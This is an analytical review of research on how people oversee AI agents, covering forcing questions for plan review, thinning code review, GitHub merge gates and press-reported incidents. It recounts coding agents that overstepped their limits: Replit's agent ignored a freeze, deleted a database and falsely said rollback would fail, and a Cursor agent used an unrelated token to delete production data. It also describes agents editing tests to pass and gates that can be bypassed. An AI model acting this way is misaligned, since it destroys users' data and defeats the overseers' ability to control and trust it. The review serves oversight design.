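Wrong advice cut the success rate from 49% to 8%, and the forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss. For the complete answer, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference small enough to be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the data give no reason to prefer having people write their own answer first over having them click once to reveal the advice.

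Forcing also left the overall score unchanged. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient in about 72% of those cases with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this difference, and it could be noise, but one would expect it if forcing makes people doubt some good advice as well as bad advice.

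### What users prefer, and who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between scrutiny and preference, in which people handled the AI's errors best with the systems they liked and trusted least. Their evidence is correlations across participants. Among the average ratings, only complexity differed reliably between forcing designs and plain explanations, while liking and trust were less than a fifth of a point lower with forcing. Users seem to have found the forcing designs mildly annoying, which may matter more over a year of daily use than in a 15-minute experiment.

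They also measured each person's Need for Cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys mental effort, and split the participants at the median. Among the high scorers, forcing cut the rate of following a wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. The drop among the low scorers, from 50% to 37%, was not reliable. The high scorers also gained more on the complete answer, but they liked and trusted the forcing designs less. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such interfaces widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't.

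That worry needs a qualification, because the low scorers followed the AI's errors less often to begin with and so had less overreliance to reduce. This was partly because they more often picked a different wrong ingredient. When the AI was wrong, the two groups improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

The experiment predates language-model agents. Its AI made one suggestion, which a participant could check by looking at the plate. An agent's plan has several steps, and each may look sensible to a reviewer even though the plan may be missing a step it needs.

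### Two kinds of question about a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first test of cognitive forcing on AI-generated plans. They paid 214 people in Britain and the United States to review an AI's work on five writing tasks, the first an easy warm-up. For each task, participants saw a plan, usually with six steps, and a finished draft based on it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written both in advance, so everyone judged the same text.

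Three of the plans contained a planted error. In one task the AI had to draw lessons from user reviews of a productivity app. Many users complained about vanishing reminders and unreliable syncing, yet step 5 of the plan was to emphasise the positives. A plan for summarising a council meeting left out the follow-up actions that the brief required. A plan for a short news summary was padded with irrelevant steps.

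Participants in four groups rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered any questions their group received, rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI. Ghosh and colleagues then checked the feedback against the known errors.

The *assumptions* group (45 people) chose at least one step and said what the AI had assumed. For the faulty step in the app task, the question was "What assumptions underlie plan step 5?" Participants could tick "Highlighting positives maintains team confidence and that is most important" or "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive", or write something else.

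The *what-if* group (50 people) answered two linked questions: "Which is the most critical step in the plan?" and then "What happens if this step fails or changes?" They answered the second in a few words of their own, and "No impact" was acceptable.

A third group (59 people) answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question. The control group (60 people) just clicked "Proceed". None of the questions had a right answer.

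| Measure | Reliable differences between groups | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the readiness rating | Assumptions more often than control and than what-if | 0.12 for each |
| Judged correctly whether the plan had an error | Assumptions better than what-if | 0.12 |
| Accepted a faulty plan (overreliance) | Assumptions less often than what-if | 0.19 |
| Rejected a sound plan | None | – |
| Workload of the whole task | None | – |
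| Mental effort of the questions | Assumptions lower than both questions together | 0.12 |
| Rated the questions helpful | Both together above assumptions and above what-if | 0.17 and 0.10 |

On these scales 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so all the effects are small.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". The evidence supports the claim about load, but it supports the claim about overreliance only in comparison with the what-if question, because no group differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". That control group may have been hard to beat because everyone, including the people with no question, had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well, which already makes a reviewer look for faults. A real approval screen with one button might leave more room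 for improvement.

Other details weaken the comparison between the two questions. The overreliance figures appear to come from a test that treated 285 judgements, three from each of 95 people, as independent, which overstates how certain the result is. The assumptions question also contained a hint. Participants who opened step 5 of the app task read an option about presenting "a balanced view of positives and negatives", which the plan had failed to do. The what-if question was the same for every task and contained no such hint. So the assumptions group may have done better because of what the options said rather than the kind of thinking the question called for.

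The paper's appendix also contradicts its main text. In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and between tasks, the assumptions group has the *lowest* accuracy, 33% against 52% for the control group. The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted errors as successes. The groups rank in exactly the reverse of their order in the main text, and the tasks with planted errors, described there as harder, come out as easier. If so, the assumptions group was accurate 67% of the time and the control group 48%, a better result than the one in the main text. But Ghosh and colleagues don't mention a reversal, and if the printed numbers are correct, the question made reviewers less accurate.

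### What helped, and what people thought helped

People who answered both questions rated them more helpful than people who answered only one, but they were no better at catching errors. Ghosh and colleagues also report that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference was not reliable. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred no question.

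The interviews suggest how questions might help. Five of the 12 participants went to the finished draft first, and three used the plan only for reference. The questions led people to look at steps and source material they had skipped. One participant, P01, began by skimming the draft without knowing how to check it. When asked about assumptions, P01 returned to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information nobody had given it. Others found the questions a nuisance. P05 said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and P06 called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful".

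Going back to the plan could be more useful to someone approving an agent's work than the answer itself. But the assumptions question always starts from a step in the plan, so reviewers can't use it to examine the step that the council plan left out.

### Null results

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from requiring users to answer prompts during a conversation with a language model. In the study, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them at ten points, for instance by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the one next to it. When a separate model detected manipulation, an animated dog barked and a prompt to reconsider appeared. Some participants could dismiss the prompt, while others had to type a reply before the chat would continue.

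Participants followed the manipulative suggestions 71.7% of the time without any help, 53.7% with the dismissible prompt, and 63.0% with the compulsory reply. The last rate was not reliably different from either of the others. The researchers had predicted that the compulsory reply would work best. The result shows that a well-timed warning can work without requiring a reply. It doesn't show that requiring one does harm, because with 30 people in each group the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

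The frequency of the prompts may explain the disappointing results. Based on the monitor's published error rates, a participant who had to reply would have been asked for a written reflection about 13 times in a 28-message conversation, including roughly four times when no manipulation was scripted.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe other people's experiments, which had mixed results. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent, and failed most clearly among those low in Need for Cognition. People were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution and had to work out the rest than when they saw no explanation, but seeing the complete solution helped even more. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions,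 cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

The psychiatric study concerns a professional task, but most of the other evidence comes from paid experiment participants, and professionals may behave differently. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that online workers have little reason to check an AI's advice because they earn more by finishing quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, pure automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases, although time pressure seemed to make it more severe. If professionals are less prone to overreliance, a compulsory question would correct fewer mistakes and interrupt more good decisions. None of these experiments tests engineers approving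 an agent's plan for a system they will have to repair if the plan is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues call for trials in real workplaces.

### How the questions fail

Reviewers who are forced to answer a question can do so without thinking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues accepted any text, so typing "ok" was enough to reopen the chat. Similarly, Bainbridge's control-room operators wrote down readings without noticing them. Ghosh and colleagues did find signs of real engagement, as people examined more steps than the one required and most of them picked plausible steps as the critical ones. But these people had five plans to review, an hour to do it and the prospect of a bonus. A programmer who gets the same what-if question on every plan will soon learn that answering "No impact" is enough to proceed.

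A company could ask reviewers questions whose answers software can check, such as "How many rows will this delete?" That makes it harder to approve a plan without reading it. But software can't mark answers to the questions that could expose a mistaken belief, such as the one about shared names and addresses. It also matters who writes the questions. If the agent that made the plan also lists the plan's assumptions, it will probably leave out any that it hasn't identified as assumptions.

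Users may also switch the questions off, as many of Claude Code's users did with approval prompts. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to resist forcing designs. Two of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed wanted the questions off by default because they thought they already read AI output critically. They may be right, but an overconfident reviewer would say the same. An employer can remove the option to switch the questions off, but will then get more empty answers.

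Adding more questions doesn't seem to help. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the group that answered both questions caught no more errors than the other groups and found the questions more demanding than the assumptions group did. The researchers suggest that a second question may divide attention. Poonsiriwong and colleagues saw something similar in a different part of their experiment, where they briefed some participants on manipulation before the chat and had half of these practice writing a manipulative message. The two halves then followed bad suggestions at nearly the same rate, 59.3% and 60.0%.

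Questions can also lead people to reject good advice, judging by the averages in the meal experiment. But in the plan experiment, the assumptions group rejected sound plans no more often than the control group.

Finally, even if a question slows approval, refusing may still be harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer who finds a fault while answering the question may be tempted to dismiss it as minor if refusing the plan means writing three paragraphs on how to fix it. Refusing should take no more work than approving, and reviewers should be able to leave the explanation until later.

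### Saving the questions for a few decisions

Buçinca and colleagues' answer to the problem of annoyance is to use the strongest forcing designs in only a small fraction of cases, where software predicts that they will improve the decision. They proposed this without testing it. Their own numbers allow a rough calculation of when a question pays for itself. Let *p* be the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, *g* the gain in right decisions on those, and *h* the loss in right decisions on the sound ones. Let *L* be the cost of accepting a wrong proposal, *C* the cost of spoiling a sound one, and *T* the cost of the reviewer's time. A question is worth asking when

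*p* × *g* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *C* + *T*

In the meal experiment, *g* was about 0.19 and *h* about 0.05. If both kinds of error are equally bad and we ignore the reviewer's time, asking the question is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If 3% of plans are wrong, it is worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan is more than eight times as bad as spoiling a good one. If one plan in a thousand is wrong, accepting a bad plan must be about 260 times as bad.

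Mistakenly deleting a company's only customer records could easily pass that test, but a badly named variable never will. The calculation therefore favours asking questions only when the stakes are high, although its numbers come from research that used photographs of food. It also assumes that people catch the same share of errors however rare they are. Research on low prevalence suggests that they catch a smaller share of rare errors, so the true ratios are probably higher.

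There is little direct evidence for the proposal. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite security research in which warnings that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision, and other research in which people stopped noticing repeated warnings. Both findings fit the idea that interruptions work while they are unusual. The results of Yan's study fit it less well, and none of the experiments on questions varied how often the questions appeared.

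It is also hard to choose which decisions reviewers should be questioned about. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the AI's own uncertainty as one signal, but in their experiment, displaying the AI's confidence when it was unsure had no measurable benefit. High stakes are easier to identify than errors, because software can recognise that a plan accesses the live database, sends money or can't be reversed, all without judging whether the plan is right. It can then ask one question about that step, such as "What would you restore this from?"

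## Reviewing code that agents write before it is merged

After someone approves an agent's plan, the agent writes the code, and a second handoff follows. Programmers keep a project in a repository, a shared store that records every version of its files. The main branch is the version from which the company builds its product. A pull request proposes a change to that branch and shows which lines it adds and removes, so that other programmers can comment, ask for corrections or approve. Merging puts the change into the main branch. At many companies, software then releases it to customers automatically, so the merge is the last step that needs a person.

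This handoff suits reviewers better than Claude Code's prompts do because the change is complete and the reviewer can run it before deciding. A programmer can also usually undo a bad change with another pull request, called a revert.

### What the merge gate locks

GitHub lets a repository's owner protect the main branch. It then blocks any merge that fails the conditions the owner has turned on.

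| Condition | What GitHub checks | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Required reviewers | Enough people other than the author have clicked "approve" | Whether they read the change |
| Automated tests | The tests the owner named report success | Whether those tests would expose the fault |
| Dismissal of old approvals | Nobody has changed the code since the approval | Whether the second approval involved a second look |

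All three are hard stops for an ordinary programmer and for an agent working through that programmer's account. By default, however, GitHub lets administrators merge anyway, and the owner has to turn on a separate setting to apply the protection to them. Even then, an administrator can switch the protection off, merge, and switch it back on. For an agent with administrator credentials, all three are therefore closer to warnings.

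Dismissing old approvals is optional, and it matters more with agents than it did with people because an agent may respond to a comment or a failing test by pushing more code within minutes. Without dismissal, an approval given at noon also covers whatever the agent adds at one o'clock.

Passing test results can be misleading. An agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test, and include that edit in the same pull request as the code. Repository owners can require a particular person's approval for changes to the test files. GitHub also counts a test job as successful if a condition in its configuration causes it to be skipped.

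GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. If an agent uses the programmer's account, GitHub treats the programmer as the author, so a second person has to approve the pull request. If the agent has its own account, the programmer who gave it the task may be able to approve the pull request without a second person.

### Gates that break and gates that nobody attends to

In the book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes mechanical gates from attentional ones. A mechanical gate blocks an action until the system detects some condition, such as a valid signature, but that condition may not establish what people assume it does. An attentional gate shows a person the evidence and asks for a decision, but the person may click without examining the evidence. A required review combines the two, because the system blocks the merge until a reviewer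 approves it. The block can work correctly on every merge even if the reviewers never look at the code.

Mechanical gates also break. Jarmak had built an approval queue for decisions her agents were not allowed to make. An agent could prepare an action, but only a person could release it. When she audited the queue, she found that some scripts failed open, meaning they carried on when a component they needed was missing. Commands could also run without the validation the gate was supposed to apply. The system could therefore report that an approval existed while an action bypassed the person. Another of her systems had a gate meant to stop agents from changing code until they had reproduced the fault they were fixing, but it stopped enforcing this when one program was missing from the machine.

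These are two cases from one engineer's systems, and she doesn't estimate how common such failures are. But the audit is easy for others to repeat. She advises running it in a contained environment, removing each component the gate depends on, and then trying a rejection, an edit, a timeout and an outdated approval to see whether the action still goes through. For a merge gate, that means using every account with access, including the agent's, to try to merge a rejected pull request.

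Reviewers' attention is harder to test. Jarmak borrows four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer must be able to stop the action, see the relevant evidence, decide without pressure that forces the answer, and intend to do the job. She notes that nobody has validated this framework empirically. A reviewer with forty pull requests waiting arguably fails the third condition, however good the interface is.

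### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business-software company that had several hundred engineers and did not cap spending on AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

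The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of the increase. The main estimate of its effect is a rise of 1.46 times, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues in the same months. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

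Company-wide, pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The table applies the later shares to the growth in volume, assuming that the earlier shares describe early 2025.

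| Human review | Of 100 pull requests before | Share by April 2026 | Of the 310 that took their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 21% | about 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | about 50% | about 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 32% | about 100 |

So people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but they couldn't comment on 3.1 times as many. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, and reviewers approved nearly all the extra pull requests without comment. Silent approval doesn't prove inattention, since a sound ten-line change may need no comment. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which should have given reviewers more to say.

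Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. No GitHub setting prevents this kind of override, because the people who control the merge requirements can always change them.

### Whether more bad code got through

The usual signals showed no problem, but they are limited measures of quality here. The share of pull requests that merged stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure because the standard for merging had become more lenient. Reverts are more informative, but they count only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo instead of patching.

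At April 2026 levels of AI use, the average developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They did check whether developers returned to fix their own AI-written work. Within seven days of merging a pull request labelled as AI-written, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were therefore doing more work overall, with little shift toward repairs. The test misses any fault that a colleague fixed or that surfaced months later.

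He and colleagues conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality and can't rule out a slower one. That seems right. They cite a 2026 study which found that programmers rewrite agents' code more often after it merges, but also a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI help.

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than others of the same size by the same author, and drew about 9% more human comments. He and colleagues read this as a sign of engagement. The longer time could equally reflect waiting, since it includes the hours a pull request sits in a queue.

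### Pull requests that nobody else reads

Human review has also thinned in open-source projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight points lower for those with traces of AI, though the gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally. For the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, a volume that usually indicates automation, the share reviewed by people fell from about half to under 30% by the end of the study period.

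Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as reduced attention, but the median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code. Reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as many lines. That would match the steady three a month in the company data.

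*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their creator. Contributors with little stake in the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For pull requests people wrote without AI, the pattern was reversed, and outsiders waited longer. Outsiders would seem to need closer review, since they know the code least. However, the study doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because people may use AI for smaller or safer changes.

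### Amazon's sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't check out or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology, then asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting. His briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many systems or customers. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the note listed AI use without established safeguards among the contributing factors.

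Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026) and called the review of the site's reliability "part of normal business". It did not blame AI for the outage in either statement. The rule is known from the leaked note, and no figures on outages, review times or refusals under it seem to have appeared since.

The rule is an attentional gate with a weak trigger, because it depends on engineers declaring that AI helped them. Reviewers can't easily spot undeclared AI code themselves. In a 2024 laboratory study that Jarmak describes, Tang and colleagues found that 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written code. When told that code was machine-written, the developers checked more and repaired it better, though with more mental effort. A label might therefore help Amazon's senior engineers, but it will help less if nearly every change carries one. At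 He and colleagues' company, about 90% of changes did by April 2026.

The rule also gives the extra work to the people with the least spare time. If the worry is how much damage a bad change could do, releasing each change to a small share of customers first would limit that damage even when the senior engineer has missed the fault, much as a limit on the whole basket would have done at Citigroup. The reports describe only the required signature, so Amazon may well do this already.

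### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Senior engineers can judge AI-written code because they spent years writing their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents destroys this kind of competence ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They extend Bainbridge's point that operators lose their skill without practice, arguing that agents take over the work that keeps reviewers competent and leave them a stream of approvals.

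This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It gives fairly good evidence that people over-rely on AI and that their attention fades during long sessions. Its evidence on programmers who oversee agents comes from self-reports and descriptions of working habits, in which experienced developers trust an agent's plan to match what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. One of the more striking pieces of evidence for actual loss of ability is a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity, but writing an essay is very different from reviewing code.

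Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide closer evidence. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were not significantly faster on average, and they ended up worse at understanding its concepts, reading its code and finding bugs, the skills a reviewer needs. But these developers hadn't yet acquired those skills, so the experiments don't show that an expert loses them by reviewing agents' work for a year. Testing the same reviewers over time on code with known faults would show whether this happens.

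Mitchell and colleagues also conflate approval fatigue with loss of skill, which a company should treat separately. Approval fatigue sets in within a session, as it may have among Anthropic's testers, and a rest could cure it, whereas loss of skill would take months to develop and rest would not reverse it.

### The feedback loop

The most original part of the argument is a potential feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. A tired or out-of-touch reviewer approves quickly. The agent's developer treats approvals as a sign of success and uses them in training or evaluation. The next version of the agent becomes better at getting approved by writing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make scrutiny even harder, and the cycle repeats.

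Some links in this loop have support. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and users prefer flattering models and trust them more. The complete loop is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues give no case in which training on approvals of an agent's work produced an agent that people found harder to check. Merges would be a tempting signal, since they are plentiful and take no extra work to collect. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests had a human approval with no comment, so a developer who trained on merges would be relying largely on those approvals. Later outcomes, such as reverts and bug reports, would make a better signal, but they arrive slowly.

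One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks for authorisation, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The distinction between agents and search engines is persuasive. The claim about the pace of change is hard to test, and the self-reports they add to support it would look much the same during a temporary period of adjustment.

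Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that tools help, but a worn-out reviewer doesn't read explanations, explanations can be wrong, and no interface fixes an overlong shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of food supports the first point.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on human preferences can't be the remedy if the humans' judgement has already declined. They don't address a more practical version of the objection, which is that an automated reviewer that isn't perfectly aligned could still replace a person at a particular check if it did that check better. Anthropic's classifier, for example, was much better than its testers at stopping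 dangerous commands. Bodkin and colleagues address this version more directly, holding that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. That standard seems excessive for a change to a website's colours, but it is easier to defend for the code that trains the next AI model, which is the case they have in mind.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues list come mostly from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and hardly any have been tried with people who oversee coding agents. Three of the remedies apply directly to code review.

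In *batch review*, the agent finishes a logical unit of work before presenting it, so the reviewer judges related changes together. A pull request already works this way if it is small enough to read.

*Rotation* moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. It should relieve fatigue, and the periods without AI also give people practice.

*Work without AI* is the only one of the three that directly targets skill. It probably reduces output only modestly. If a developer produces about half as much without AI, one day without it in a month of twenty working days lowers the month's output by about 2.5%. It is unknown whether one day a month is enough to maintain a skill.

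Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping targets that reward volume and not letting anyone who gains from an approval act as the reviewer. The company with the doubling goal, by contrast, gave every engineer a target for merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held up a colleague's change also slowed the company's progress toward its goal. Managers could instead track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. They concede that this is workplace surveillance, and that people who know the measure will learn to satisfy it, for instance by leaving the page open.

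Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts pick a finished piece of work and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and without AI help, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until someone could. Clicking "approve" wouldn't be enough to pass an audit, and the prospect of one would give people a reason to read the code beforehand.

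The audits would catch widespread ignorance more readily than occasional lapses. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, 90 audits are needed for the same chance. No laboratory has tried the method, and the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would not require the company to stop anything.

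## Agents that deleted production data, and locks on irreversible actions

A programmer can usually undo a bad merge with another pull request, but can recover a deleted production database, which holds a company's live customer data, only if a copy survives. Between July 2025 and April 2026, press reports described three incidents in which coding agents deleted live data or a live system. Each time, somebody had expected a person to approve such a step first, but the agent went ahead without approval.

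### Replit's agent, July 2025

Replit's platform lets people build and publish software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app with it. According to SaaStr, the app's database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his approval, and he repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and then deleted the database. According to Fortune (2025), when he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and LatestLY reproduces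 his 18 July post reporting that the rollback had worked.

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to account for its actions writes something plausible that a person might say. Its false claim about the rollback mattered more, because Lemkin was taking advice from the agent that had caused the damage while he decided whether to attempt a recovery or start again. SaaStr calls the claim deception, but it also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be enough to explain the error. The Stack quotes that documentation, which described rollback as covering database changes.

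This handoff lacked a pause because the platform didn't enforce Lemkin's instruction about when the agent should stop. The agent could reach the live data because testing and the published app shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. SaaStr says nobody could have enforced a true freeze on Replit as it then worked.

NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem. He also announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the database separation as a beta release. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

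According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one, so an agent that ignored eleven warnings today would destroy test data instead of live data. The agent reads live data through a replica, an up-to-date, read-only copy. Users can still edit live data by hand after switching editing on. Changes to the structure of the live database, such as a new column, take effect when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of the database, and waits for approval.

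### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The second incident is harder to reconstruct because the company disagrees with the people who described it to the press. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

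Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI was the cause. It says the fault affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson called the disruption brief, according to the Reuters report that WIXX carried.

These accounts differ more about blame than about the handoff. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to the Financial Times text quoted in Hacker News' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. So the handoff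 lacked a decision by someone other than the operator.

Amazon argues that the misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any tool or none, and it's true that an engineer with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer would probably have looked for a smaller repair first, and Amazon's statement doesn't address why the tool deleted the environment instead. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which makes sense whether the role or the tool was at fault. As worded, though, the rule is a check on access, so a colleague who approves an engineer's access won't see the commands that the engineer's agent later runs.

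Amazon gave a similar explanation for the later outages on its shopping site, after which it required senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that only one incident involved AI and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

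The agent needed a token, which programs use as a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the production database and the backups that Railway listed for it.

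Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

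Railway's website delayed the deletion of a volume for 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The company knew about the difference. In Railway's *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only deletions made through the website.

Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask before it ran commands. He blames Cursor for a failed safeguard, but if he had turned the prompts off, that part of the failure would look more like the previous incidents. Railway's part is clear either way, because its servers would have accepted the same request from anyone who held the token.

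### Two ways to trigger a handoff

An agent can stop because the model judges that it needs approval, or because software outside the model blocks the action until someone approves it. OpenAI's browsing agents have combined the two since 2025. The model requests confirmation before consequential steps such as placing an order. On sensitive sites such as email, a software feature called "watch mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Watch mode detects when the user is gone, but not whether a user who is present is reading.

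The one advantage of the model's own judgement is that it can cover situations nobody wrote a rule for. A good agent might notice that "clean up the old accounts" could mean two different things and ask which, whereas a rule that matches commands can't.

The two cases with detailed records are evidence against relying on an agent to ask before it destroys data. Lemkin's agent had explicit orders to ask and didn't. Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first. If that explanation is right, this was a mistake in Reason's sense, and an agent that wrongly believes it is deleting staging data has no reason to ask.

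Even an agent that reliably asks before destructive actions will sometimes fail to ask if it acts often enough. If a company's agents take 20 destructive actions a month and ask before 95% of them, they would still take one a month without asking.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes that an application should carry a written specification of what its agents may do and where they must pause for a person. Separate software should enforce the specification, so that these limits don't depend on an agent's self-restraint. Crane reached the same conclusion, calling the rules in an agent's instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

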